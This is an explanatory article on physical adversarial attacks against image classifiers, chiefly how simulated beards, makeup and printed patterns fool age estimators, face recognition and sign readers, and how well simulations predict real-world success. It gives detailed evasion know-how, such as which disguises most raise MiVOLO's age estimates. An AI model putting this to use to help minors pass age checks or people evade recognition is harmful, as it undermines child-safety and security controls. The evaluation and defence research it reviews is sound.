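# Generated physical attacks as tests of deployed classifiers, and when simulation predicts real-world success

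## What a simulated attack is and what it would have to predict

A simulated attack is an image in which software has drawn the effect of a physical attack that nobody carried out. A physical attack changes what a camera sees in order to fool a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes such as "adult" and "minor". Online age checks, face-matching gates and the sign readers in cars depend on classifiers, and someone might try to fool them with a false beard, printed spectacle frames or stickers on a road sign. Testing such tricks on real people and real roads is slow and expensive, and testing them with children raises ethical problems. Many testers therefore use a generative model, a program that produces or edits images, to add the trick to existing photographs, and then count how often the classifier goes wrong.

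Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) tested age estimators this way in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*. They took photographs of people aged 10 to 21 from public research collections, used a commercial image editor to add a beard, and recorded each estimator's predicted age. MiVOLO, a published age-estimation model, estimated one 12-year-old's age as 13 before the edit and 33 after it.

The estimate of 33 comes from one model and one image file, and may not hold for a real child of 12 who buys a costume beard and sits down in front of a phone. The real beard may shine or have a visible edge, the phone may be pointing up from the child's lap in a dim bedroom, and the website may use a different estimator or require a short video instead of a still. Shen and colleagues chose simulation to avoid putting cosmetics on minors and photographing them. They acknowledge that real cosmetics may behave differently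 under varying light, angles and skin types, and that they did not test video checks. Their image editor also produces a somewhat different beard each time it runs. Edited photographs can't show whether children try this at all, or how often.

### Classifiers, attackers and what attackers know

A classifier counts as deployed when its output decides something in a working product. Many classifiers produce a number first and a decision afterwards. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, write the decision of an age check as

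h(x) = 1 if f(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where f(x) is the estimated age for image x, τ is the threshold, and 1 means "old enough". The threshold makes success an all-or-nothing matter. In the pictures that Shen and colleagues print, a drawn beard moved MiVOLO's estimate for an 11-year-old from 13 to 17, and for a 14-year-old from 15 to 21. With the threshold at 18, only the 14-year-old gets through. So the success of a beard depends on whose face it goes on, and a test set full of 16-year-olds will tend to give a higher figure than one full of ten-year-olds, with the same model and the same beard.

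Testers report that figure in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, images or video frames in which the attack produces the intended error. Which of these the tester counts matters a lot, because ten seconds of video of one man in one pair of glasses can supply hundreds of frames but is still a single attempt. The flip rate is the share of initially correct decisions that become wrong after a change, so it excludes children whom the model already took for adults.

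A physically realizable attack is a change that a person could make to a real face, object or scene rather than to the image file. The phrase goes back to *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which pointed out that someone facing a camera controls her appearance but can't precisely control the resulting pixels. Biometrics specialists use an overlapping term, presentation attack, for showing the camera something other than the user's own unaltered face, such as a photo, a screen, a mask or heavy makeup.

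Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. A white-box attacker can inspect the model and compute which change to the image will push its output in the desired direction, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's answers. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), black-box attackers usually build the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and rely on transfer, which means that the attack also works on the target model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) attributes transfer to weaknesses or decision boundaries that different models share.

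A costume beard needs none of this, since nobody tunes it to a particular model. But a tester who cannot access a commercial age check, and tests bearded photographs on a public model instead, still depends on transfer because the public model is a surrogate for the product.

### From printed noise to drawn beards

The early work concerned adversarial examples, images that a model misclassifies because of changes so slight that a person may not notice them. Until 2016, research on neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed the altered file straight into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photographs automatically and ran them through Inception, a standard image classifier. Many of the images were still misclassified,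 although the researchers had made no allowance for the printing. They also held some of the printouts up to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them too.

In the same year, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition. On image files, they could make a recogniser fail every time by altering the whole face, with an average change per pixel of only 1.7. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, so it would not work when worn. They therefore confined the alteration to spectacle frames, allowed it to be bold, and used only colours that a printer can reproduce. On files, the frames succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts. Three of the researchers then wore printed frames at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows. Between 80% and 100% of each wearer's images escaped recognition. Success at impersonating a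 particular person ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target, and under a stricter threshold it fell to zero for two of the six impersonations.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) summarizes the dispute that followed in 2017 over whether such attacks would work outdoors. Lu and colleagues had filmed altered stop signs outdoors and found that the changes hardly affected a sign detector. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got the misreading they wanted in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the Eykholt group's pictures and videos through two standard detectors, which detected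 the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

The two results are compatible. Eykholt's classifier received images that the researchers had already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and the box it draws rarely fits exactly. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and slant, and that there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector. The second claim was soon outdated, since the published version of the sticker paper mentions that the group had extended its method to YOLO, one of the two detectors.

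Generative models came into use around 2018, when Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a neural network to design eyeglass frames instead of adjusting one pattern pixel by pixel (*Adversarial Generative Nets*). Their later version, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), reports frames that are more robust and less conspicuous than earlier ones. Makeup attacks came next. Shen and colleagues trace them from generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones) in 2021 and 2022 to diffusion models (which turn random noise into an image step by step) in 2024. All of these makeup attacks targeted face recognition, and their makers used a model's gradients or outputs to tune them.

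The image editors now in use need no tuning, but their output no longer specifies an object to make. An attacker can print the file for a pair of adversarial frames, cut the frames out and wear them. An edited photograph of a bearded child only shows a beard that somebody would still have to find or make, and that may not exist in quite that form.

### Expectation over transformation

Attackers who do tune a pattern face the problem that a slight turn of the head or a cloud over the sun can undo it. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′, close to the original x, that maximises log P(y | x′), the log of the probability the model gives to the wrong answer y. Expectation over transformation instead maximises

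the average, over transformations t drawn at random from T, of log P(y | t(x′)),

and keeps the average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x) small. T is a range of things that might happen to the image on its way to the model: rotation, a change of size, more or less light, camera noise. The program draws a batch of them, scores the pattern under each, adjusts the pattern to raise the average, and repeats. For solid objects T includes rendering the object from different sides, and it can include the colour errors of the printer.

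In practice T stands in for the physical world, both when attackers build patterns and when testers score them. Athalye and colleagues call it a proxy distribution and say that their method guarantees nothing about views outside it. They also found that a wider T generally requires a more visible alteration. Eykholt's group objected that synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects, so it also used photographs of real signs taken at various distances and angles.

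Across 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the wrong answer under an average of 96.4% of random transformations, but those transformations came from the same T for which the program had optimised the images, so the figure shows only that the optimisation worked. Across 200 simulated solid objects, the classifier gave the wrong answer in an average of 83.4% of rendered views. The group then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball an espresso in 59.

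The closeness of the simulated 83.4% to the printed turtle's 82% doesn't show that simulation predicted reality accurately. The 83.4% is an average over 200 objects that varied widely, the two printed objects were optimised over a broader T than the simulated ones, and the baseball, made in the same way as the turtle, came out 23 points lower. The two prints do show that physical adversarial objects can exist.

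### From the drawing to the decision

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between success in simulation and success in the real world. It has four parts, all of which affect the false beard.

A drawn attack first has to be made physical, for example by gluing on a costume beard or pencilling in stubble. The fabrication gap is the difference between the attack as drawn and the attack as printed, worn or painted. For printed patterns, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which reports tests with a printer and a phone camera, identifies printing distortion as the major obstacle. For beards, the result already depends on how the beard is drawn. Sarridis and colleagues got an average flip rate of 20.8% when they drew beard stubble as a simple overlay and 36.3% when a diffusion model painted the beard in. Their study didn't test worn beards, so it can't show which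 method is closer to a beard on a real chin.

The capture gap is the difference that distance, angle, light and the camera itself make when the wearer is photographed. For road signs, Eykholt and colleagues add weather and dirt on the lens. Sharif and colleagues deliberately kept this gap small by using a windowless room. It may be fairly small for selfies too, since a child at home can choose the light and hold still, whereas nobody can control these conditions for a car driving past a sign.

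The system gap is the difference between fooling one model on one image and fooling the whole product. In a typical face recognition system, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a pre-processing module cleans up and aligns the face before it reaches the model. The model's output is then compared with a threshold, and the owner may have added other checks, such as a test for a live person or a look at the account's past activity. The stop-sign dispute was about this gap, and Sarridis and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their errors would persist in a system with other signals. Tests on complete products, such as phones that unlock by face or commercial cars, cover fabrication, capture and the system together, so they are more useful as forecasts. However, when an attack fails in such a test, it can be hard to tell which part stopped it.

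The attack mix is the set of attacks tried across all attackers, and how often each is tried, in a test or in the world. Children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) mentioned a Santa beard, but also an older cousin's face. In the survey covered by Fortune's *gen alpha using makeup to pass age verification tech online* (2026), the most common trick was entering a false birthday. A test that uses only drawn beards and lipstick gives these methods zero weight.

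An attack's real-world success rate can be higher than its simulated one. In the 2024 printing experiments, the attacks tuned to the printer and camera did very well when printed but poorly on the original image files, so a tester who had looked only at the files would have dismissed them.

### Existence, ranking and rate

How much the gap matters depends on the claim. An existence claim (that a weakness exists) needs only one success under the stated conditions. MiVOLO's age estimate of 33 is enough to show that MiVOLO reacts strongly to a drawn beard. Showing that a real beard can get a real child past a particular website would also take only one success, but it would have to be with a real beard, a real child and that website. A failure proves much less, because another drawing, or the physical version of the same one, might still succeed.

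A ranking claim is about which attack is stronger or which model is weaker. It can hold despite a large gap between simulated and physical results, as long as the gap doesn't change the order. Kurakin and colleagues found a case where it did. They compared three ways of altering images, at the strongest setting they tried on printed images, and measured how often the classifier still gave the right label. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

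| Method of alteration | Right label, image files | Right label, photographs of printouts |
|---|---|---|
| Single step ("fast") | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The methods rank in the opposite order once the images are printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the stepwise methods find subtler alterations, which printing and photographing destroy. When they kept only the images whose attacks had succeeded on file with high confidence, the share of attacks that failed on paper rose for both stepwise methods, from 40.4% to 60.0% and from 72.2% to 87.5%. Selecting for success in simulation therefore made simulation a worse predictor for these methods, though it helped for the single-step method. Each figure rests on about a hundred images, and the set of images varies between figures,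 so small differences mean little, but the change from 1% to 60% is large.

Drawn beards are a different sort of attack, and there is no reason to expect the same reversal. But a simulation can still be more realistic for some attacks than for others. If an image editor paints convincing beards and unconvincing foundation, a comparison of beards with makeup partly measures how well the editor draws each one. Comparing two models on the same pictures is safer, though it still assumes that switching to real beards and makeup would affect both models in the same way.

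A rate claim, which is about how often attacks succeed in use, requires the most evidence. For each attack i, let wᵢ be its share of real attempts, sᵢ the share of those attempts that get past the model when a person makes them in front of a camera, and cᵢ the share of these that also get past the rest of the deployed system. The overall rate is the sum of wᵢ × sᵢ × cᵢ over all attacks. A simulation gives an estimate of sᵢ, before any correction for fabrication and capture. It gives no information about wᵢ, and usually none about cᵢ.

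An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing terms can matter. It generously assumes that every sᵢ from the simulation is exactly right.

| Attack (invented numbers) | Success against the model | Share of real attempts | Successes per 100 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beard | 60% | 5% | 3 |
| Makeup | 20% | 15% | 3 |
| Photo held up to the camera | 5% | 80% | 4 |

A tester who tries each of the three attacks equally often will report a success rate of 28%, but the rate is 10% when the attacks occur in their real proportions. If the product has a further check that stops half of the attacks that get past the model, the rate falls to 5%. This assumes that the check stops half of each type of attack. A check that caught every held-up photo and nothing else would leave 6%.

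The mix of methods also changes when the defence changes. Suppose the owner of this invented product finds a way to block held-up photos completely. If the mix stayed the same, successes against the model would fall from 10 per hundred attempts to 6. But 80 of every hundred people have lost their method. If half of them give up and the other 40 divide evenly between beards and makeup, that leaves 25 attempts with beards and 35 with makeup. At the old success rates, 15 and 7 of these succeed, for a total of 22, or 11 after the further check, compared with 5 before photos were blocked. People who switch to beards might be clumsier with them than those who chose them first, but they would not have to work it out alone. The children in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* describe picking up their methods by trial and error, from rumour, from friends and through online searches.

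## Simulated beards and makeup tested on age estimators

Two 2026 studies tested age estimators on hundreds or thousands of photographs with digitally added disguises. Shen and colleagues used a commercial image editor and an age threshold of 18. Sarridis and colleagues used mainly simple drawn overlays and a threshold of 13, the minimum age on Instagram and Facebook. In both studies, beards were the most effective single change on average, and some models failed far more often than others. But the percentages depend heavily on how the software drew the disguises and which faces were counted, and some of the makeup result may be noise.

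### The two experiments

Shen and colleagues took 329 photographs from eight public research collections, 168 showing minors aged 10 to 17 and 161 showing young adults aged 18 to 21. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make four versions of each photograph, one each with a beard, grey hair, makeup and wrinkles. To make a version with all four changes, their own software merged the pixels changed by the single edits, giving the beard priority where edits overlapped.

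The researchers tested eight of the 34 models in an earlier benchmark, Ren's *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (2026). Five are specialised age estimators. The other three are general-purpose vision-language models, which accept images and answer in words. The researchers asked these three only how old the person looked.

The main measure is the attack conversion rate, which Shen and colleagues define for each model as

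(images estimated under 18 before the edit and 18 or over after it) ÷ (images estimated under 18 before the edit).

| Change | Usable images | Conversion rate, lowest to highest model | Average conversion rate | Change in mean estimated age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 307 | 28–69% | 47% | +3.6 years |
| Grey hair | 326 | 13–33% | 23% | +2.1 years |
| Makeup | 314 | 29–49% | 37% | +0.05 years |
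| Wrinkles | 315 | 19–34% | 27% | +1.5 years |
| All four | 286 | 59–83% | 69% | +7.7 years |

Sarridis and colleagues tested seven models on pictures of younger children from three public collections. The children were aged 6 to 12 in one collection, 3 to 9 in another, and 4 to 6 or 8 to 13 in the third. A program located the features of each face and drew beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick over them, changing nothing else in the picture. The drawings were deliberately crude, to approximate what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. The flip rate averaged 20.8% for stubble, 9.9% for lipstick, 4.8% for eye makeup and 2.5% for the moustache.

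The models in those averages differed widely in vulnerability. Stubble flipped 42.5% to 61.4% of MiVOLO's correct decisions, depending on the collection, but only 0.2% to 7.3% of those made by the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6. SigLIP2, which matches images with text, was more vulnerable to lipstick than to stubble in every collection.

### What the conversion rate counts

The conversion rate's denominator includes every image that the model estimated under 18, and almost half of the photographs show adults. If a model estimates a 19-year-old's age as 17 and a drawn beard raises the estimate to 21, the image counts as a successful attack, even though the model now correctly classifies the person as an adult. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the denominator includes such adults but don't report how many.

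These adults probably convert more easily than minors do, because a model that mistakes a 19-year-old for a minor often does so by a narrow margin. In a hypothetical example, a model estimates that 100 images show people under 18, but 20 of them show adults. If the beard converts 36 of the 80 minors and 16 of the 20 adults, the conversion rate is 52%, but the flip rate among minors is 45%. Sarridis and colleagues avoid nearly all of this problem by starting from photographs of children. Only their 8-to-13 band could include people old enough to pass a check set at 13.

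The conversion rate also excludes minors whom a model already classifies as adults in the original photographs. DEX, an older specialised model, estimated only 57 of the 329 original photographs as under 18. Even if all 57 showed minors, DEX classified at least 111 of the 168 minors (66%) as adults before any editing. DEX also has the highest conversion rates in the study, 69% for the beard and 83% for all four changes. But the 83% is based on 41 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 92%, and it covers only the few people whom DEX estimated as under 18 before editing.

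Shen and colleagues call their measure "population-agnostic" because its denominator depends on the model's estimates, not on the mix of true ages in the test set. But the numerator still depends on that mix, because in their results children aged 10 to 12 seldom cross the threshold with a single change, while those aged 15 to 17 cross most often.

The choice of threshold also matters. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a continuing test programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a common policy of setting the threshold well above the legal limit. Where the limit is 18, a check might accept people on their face alone only if their estimated age is at least 25, and ask everyone else for other proof. Shen and colleagues print MiVOLO's estimates for four children aged 11 to 15. The beard raises three of the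 estimates past 18 but only one past 25. All four changes together raise every estimate past 18, and two of them to 25 or over. Four examples chosen for a figure can't give a rate, but the researchers could have recalculated their conversion rates at 25 from the estimates they already had.

The count excludes some photographs because the editor refused or failed to alter them. Shen and colleagues say in their method description that failures did not seem to depend on age, but the numbers in their limitations section suggest otherwise. Minors made up 86% of the 22 photographs missing from the beard test and 81% of the 43 missing from the test with all four changes. The researchers infer that the true conversion rate could be higher than they report. It could also be lower, since the editor may have refused the youngest-looking faces, which are the hardest to pass off as 18 or older.

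In the published counts, MiVOLO estimated 126 of the photographs as under 18, but only 92 of those have a usable version with all four changes. About 67 of the 92 converted, which gives the reported 73%. The rate for all 126 would be 80% if the 34 missing images had all converted and 53% if none had.

### Noise and the missing control edit

Makeup converted 37% of images on average, more than wrinkles or grey hair did, but hardly changed the mean estimated age. Averaged over the eight models, the beard, grey hair and wrinkles together raised estimates by 7.6 years, and adding makeup increased this only to 7.7 years, although the software gave makeup the lowest priority when it merged the edits.

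Shen and colleagues conclude that makeup selectively pushes estimates from just below 18 to just above it. It is hard to see why makeup would do this, since the specialised models estimate age without reference to any legal limit, and the vision-language models were given no indication that 18 was important.

Random noise in the estimates would produce much the same pattern, because the conversion rate counts estimates that rise past 18 and ignores those that fall below it. In the Sarridis study, for example, the moustache overlay flipped 2.5% of correct decisions, yet average accuracy on children stayed at 87.9% because about as many wrong decisions became right. Shen and colleagues don't report how many estimates fell from adult to minor after the makeup edit. Across all model-photograph pairs, though, 74% of estimates moved by no more than three years, and 11% jumped upwards, by 5.9 years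 on average. If that 11% includes every large rise, the remaining 15% fell by more than three years.

Age estimates also vary between unedited images of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 photographs from a series of daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. The average change in estimated age from one day to the next ranged from 1 to 3.1 years across the algorithms, with a median of 1.6 years. NIST found that estimates can also shift by a few years between frames of a single phone video, in which a staff member changed expression and took off his glasses.

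If the differences follow a bell curve, a typical difference of 1.6 years corresponds to random noise with a standard deviation of 2 years. A face first estimated at 17 would then have a 31% chance of being estimated at 18 or over the second time, compared with 16% for a face first estimated at 16 and 7% for one at 15. With a standard deviation of 4 years, roughly that of the noisiest of the 33 algorithms, the chances rise to 40%, 31% and 23%. Noise alone could account for a large part of a 37% conversion rate if most of the faces started close to 18. But Kalina was an adult throughout and took a new photograph each time, so the noise in an edited picture of a teenager could be larger or smaller.

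Selecting images by their first estimate adds to the problem. Some faces, particularly those of the adults in the denominator, fall below 18 only because their first estimate happened to be low. A second estimate of these faces will tend to be higher even if the edit has no effect on apparent age.

A control edit would measure how much the editing process itself shifts age estimates. The tester sends the same photographs through the same editor with an instruction unrelated to age, such as changing the colour of the background, and measures how often estimates cross 18 anyway. Subtracting that rate from the beard's conversion rate gives a better idea of what the beard contributed. Shen and colleagues report no control edit. They also ran each edit only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

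Grey hair can serve as a rough substitute for a control on two of the specialised models, MiVOLO and DEX, since it raised their mean estimates by only 0.5 and 0.3 years. It converted 13% of MiVOLO's images and 16% of DEX's. The beard converted 52% and 69%, far more than the editor's background effect is likely to explain. Makeup converted 35% for both models, also well above grey hair. But a makeup edit redraws the skin of the whole face, whereas a hair edit can leave most of it alone, so makeup may simply introduce more noise. Makeup may also have a real effect that averages zero, if it makes some teenagers look older and others younger. A useful control would have to include an edit that redraws the skin without making the person look older.

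There is independent evidence that image editors make unrequested changes. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors, including the one that Shen and colleagues used, on two collections of celebrity photographs. That editor made about 14 unrequested changes per 100 instructions on one collection and 19 on the other. The count covers only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head direction, so it misses changes to the skin or the shape of the face. It also includes some mistakes, because the researchers detected the changes with an AI model that agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time.

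Nair and colleagues also used face recognition software to measure how much the edited face still resembled the person. Over sessions of four successive edits with the same editor, the similarity score was on average 22% lower than for the original photograph in one collection and 30% lower in the other. Part of that drop comes from the requested hats, glasses and turned heads. Shen and colleagues always started from the original photograph, so their images should have drifted less.

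Unwanted changes are more common on some faces than others. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked three other editors for changes such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner, then looked for changes in skin colour that they hadn't requested. According to two AI judges, 62% to 71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the originals. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black faces and 44% for White faces. Human raters saw the same differences between groups but judged the lightening to be slighter. Lighter or smoother skin might well affect an age estimate, and without a control edit the tester would attribute the effect to the beard.

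The instructions Shen and colleagues gave their AI image editor make the results even harder to interpret. For makeup, they asked for a result that makes the person look older, and for wrinkles, they specified the skin of a middle-aged adult. The editor can follow these instructions by ageing the face in ways that no cosmetic could. The conversion rate then partly measures how well one AI model can make a face look older to another. The editor and one of the tested models are also closely related, as both belong to the Gemini 2.5 family.

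### Two ways of drawing the same disguise

Sarridis and colleagues repeated their test with a second simulator, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2, which repainted part of each face to make realistic versions of the same four changes. The table gives averages over all seven models and three collections.

| Change | Flip rate, drawn overlay | Flip rate, diffusion model | Change in mean age, overlay | Change in mean age, diffusion model |
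|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard or stubble | 20.8% | 36.3% | +2.9 years | +6.5 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% | +1.6 years | +1.3 years |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 9.8% | −0.2 years | +0.8 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% | +0.1 years | +2.3 years |

Sarridis and colleagues take this as a sign that more realistic alterations do more damage. That fits the results for the beard and moustache, but not for the lipstick. The two simulators may also draw different things, since the overlay imitates marker pen while the diffusion model produces what looks like real hair.

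Another possible explanation is that the diffusion model repaints some skin along with the hair. Most of the moustaches in its training pictures are presumably on adults, so it may paint an adult's lip and cheeks around the moustache. Repainting the same area without hair would test this, but the study has no such control. The lipstick result does suggest that repainting a child's mouth alone does not raise the flip rate.

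The disagreement between the simulators hardly matters for showing that drawn beards can mislead age estimators. Overlays, Stable Diffusion 2 and the commercial editor used by Shen and colleagues work in quite different ways, and beards drawn by all three made estimators overestimate children's ages. An overlay leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so the errors it causes can't be a side effect of redrawing the face. Drawn facial hair strongly raises the age estimates of several published models, MiVOLO most of all.

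Claims about how the attacks rank are less secure. The beard ranks first in both simulators, but lipstick is second and the moustache last with overlays, and the diffusion model reverses those two. A company that used the overlay results to decide what to fix first would probably fix the moustache last.

The rate claim holds up least well, because a forecast needs a single success rate for a moustache against the model and the two simulators' rates differ by a factor of six. Of every 1,000 children whom the models correctly recognise as under 13, a moustache would get 25 past the check in one simulator and 157 in the other. More photographs would not resolve the difference. The 95% confidence intervals are already narrow (less than one percentage point either side of 2.5% and less than two either side of 15.7%) because they reflect only the choice of photographs. Nearly all of the uncertainty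 comes from not knowing which drawing is closer to a moustache on a real child, and no confidence interval in the study includes that. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution*, a trade press report on the study, gives the 20.8% for stubble but omits the 36.3%.

Both studies found similar results for facial hair on MiVOLO, but these don't validate each other because the tests were too different for their results to be expected to agree. Shen and colleagues drew full beards on people aged 10 to 21, used a threshold of 18, and found a conversion rate of 52%. Sarridis and colleagues drew stubble on younger children, used a threshold of 13, and found flip rates of 42.5% to 61.4%.

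Even if the simulators had agreed, a rate for a real website would have to take account of who tries to get in. Hanaoka and colleagues propose a measure that does this, which they call ineffectiveness. For each age a below the legal limit, let nₐ be the share of the population who are that age, pₐ the likelihood that such a person would try to defeat the check, and eₐ the share of them whom the check wrongly accepts. The ineffectiveness is

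(sum of nₐ × pₐ × eₐ) ÷ (sum of nₐ × pₐ).

To illustrate a limit of 18, Hanaoka and colleagues assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, with the likelihood falling steeply with each year younger. They describe these assumptions as ad hoc. If every age group were the same size, 17-year-olds would make up 63% of those trying, so the overall rate would depend mostly on them. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or cosmetics, but a simulation could supply a value of eₐ for bearded faces at each age. Neither of the two studies weights its average by how likely children of each age are to try.

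### Which models and which faces

Shen and colleagues found that the beard converted an average of 31% of images for the vision-language models and 57% for the specialised ones. Grey hair converted more images for the vision-language models (28%) than for the specialised ones (20%). With all four changes, the ranges overlap, at 59% to 71% for the vision-language models and 63% to 83% for the specialised ones, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance. Even within this study, therefore, whether vision-language models are harder to fool depends on which changes are applied.

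Recognition of celebrities could also distort the comparison, because three of the eight collections that Shen and colleagues used consist of celebrities. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) found that many vision-language models partly recognise famous people and base their age estimates on what they have memorised instead of on the face. The effect was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which was also in the Shen study, and shifted its estimates by about 1.5 years on average. For most of these models, estimates for known celebrities also changed less when the researchers degraded the image, so the models looked more robust than they were.

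This could have lowered the vision-language models' conversion rates, though perhaps not by much. Imgrund and colleagues found that a model that recognises a star tends to give the star's current age. Such a model would put a childhood photograph of a middle-aged actor far above 18 before any edit, so the image would be excluded from the conversion rate. Sarridis and colleagues also used photographs of mostly ordinary people, and LLaVA-1.6 was still the model least affected by stubble in all three collections. That is fair evidence that LLaVA-1.6 relies less on facial hair than the other six models do, but weaker evidence about vision-language models in general, because stubble flipped between 7.4% and 16.5% of decisions by Qwen2.5-VL, the study's other vision-language model.

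Sarridis and colleagues also compared groups of children aged 3 to 9 in one collection, using the overlays and averaging over the models. Stubble flipped 24.0% of correct decisions for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, compared with 17.7% for White and 13.9% for East Asian children. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for lipstick (10.2% and 7.8%) and eye makeup (4.8% and 2.4%). The differences for stubble (19.2% and 17.9%) and the moustache (2.0% and 1.9%) were small. The researchers give no margins of error for any of these figures.

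Shen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their study: they drew beards on girls as well as boys and did not report the results separately, although a beard on a girl would look odd to a human observer. In the Sarridis study, stubble worked at least as well on girls as on boys, so this oddness does not seem to make the attack less effective against the models.

The differences by ethnicity could have several causes. The models may rely more on facial hair for some groups, or may already estimate some groups as older, which would leave those children closer to the threshold. The overlay may also look more natural on some skin tones than on others. Overlays are still better than image editors for this comparison, because Seo and colleagues found that editors make unrequested changes to some groups more often than to others.

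### Retraining on drawn disguises

Sarridis and colleagues also tried to repair the models. They kept each model's image features fixed and trained a small new classifier on them to decide whether a face is under 13. The training set included some children with the drawn overlays. The most effective of five training methods, called BPA, groups training images with similar features and weights the groups so that unusual cases count for more. With overlays on only 1% of the training images of children, BPA reduced MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble from 61.4% to 3.7%, while ordinary training on the same images reduced it to 34.3%.

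The test used the same four overlays as the training, drawn by the same program on other photographs from the same collection. The repaired classifiers may have learned to ignore stubble in general, or only stubble as this program draws it. Sarridis and colleagues had a second simulator but report no test of the repaired classifiers on its output. The original models reacted so differently to overlaid and realistic moustaches that success with overlays is little reason to expect success with realistic moustaches, let alone real hair.

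Another problem is that the researchers added overlays only to training pictures of children, so a classifier could score well by learning that drawn stubble is a sign of a child. Both measures of the repair count only decisions about children, so a classifier that rejected everyone would get a perfect score. The results don't show how often the repaired classifiers reject people aged 13 or over, including young men with real stubble. Testing them on older faces with and without the same overlays would show whether they had learned this shortcut.

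An experiment of this kind could give a sound comparison of age estimators on edited images if it included a control edit, repeated runs and at least two simulators, and it would cost little. It would not show how often real disguises succeed, because both studies edited photographs rather than real faces. Sarridis and colleagues call for tests on photographs of people who have physically changed their appearance. Using adults in such tests would avoid the ethical problem that led Shen and colleagues to simulate, and researchers have already photographed adults wearing makeup intended to make them look older.

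## Laboratory trials with real makeup, masks and printed patches

A laboratory trial repeats a simulated attack with physical materials. Someone wears the makeup or fixes the printed pattern to a car, and the researchers film the result and count the errors again. This measures the fabrication gap and whatever part of the capture gap is covered by the distances, lighting and wearers the researchers choose. It seldom measures the system gap, because the target is usually a published model rather than a commercial product.

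### Computed makeup on twenty faces

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, tested face recognition, where the wearer wants to go unrecognised. Their percentages therefore don't apply to a child with a costume beard, but their method could be copied to test age checks. They put twenty volunteers, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28, on the watch list of a system that used two corridor cameras and ArcFace, a published recognition model. They designed the makeup on a portrait of each volunteer, using a second model, FaceNet, as the surrogate. They used a virtual makeup tool to add everyday-looking makeup to the parts of the face that mattered most to FaceNet, until it no longer recognised the portrait. A makeup artist then copied the design onto the volunteer's face.

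Each volunteer walked down the corridor three times: with no makeup, with the computed makeup and with makeup chosen at random.

| Makeup | Portraits that ArcFace recognised on screen | Frames in which it recognised the walker, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | all 20 | 47.57% |
| Random | all 20 | 33.73% |
| Computed | none | 1.22% |

The walk without makeup matters because people are hard to recognise in the corridor. A tester who filmed only the computed makeup would report that the system failed to recognise the wearer in 98.78% of frames, although it would have failed in more than half of those frames without any makeup.

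The random makeup tested whether any makeup would have worked as well as the computed makeup. It cut the system's recognitions by 29% compared with bare faces, while the computed makeup cut them by 97%. The random makeup was also slightly more colourful on average, so the computed makeup worked better because of where and how the makeup artist applied it, not because it was heavier.

Random makeup had no effect on screen, and Guetta and colleagues remark of that result that ordinary makeup may not fool a recogniser. In the corridor, however, it reduced the share of frames recognised from 47.57% to 33.73%, so the simulation understated its effect. The likely reason is that a clear frontal portrait scores far above the recognition threshold, so makeup can lower the score without changing the decision. In the corridor, about half of the bare-faced frames already fall below the threshold, and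 many of the others are probably just above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, random makeup had to lower them by only 0.36 standard deviations to cause this drop, while computed makeup lowered them by about 2.2. A test on good portraits will detect the larger effect but can easily miss the smaller one.

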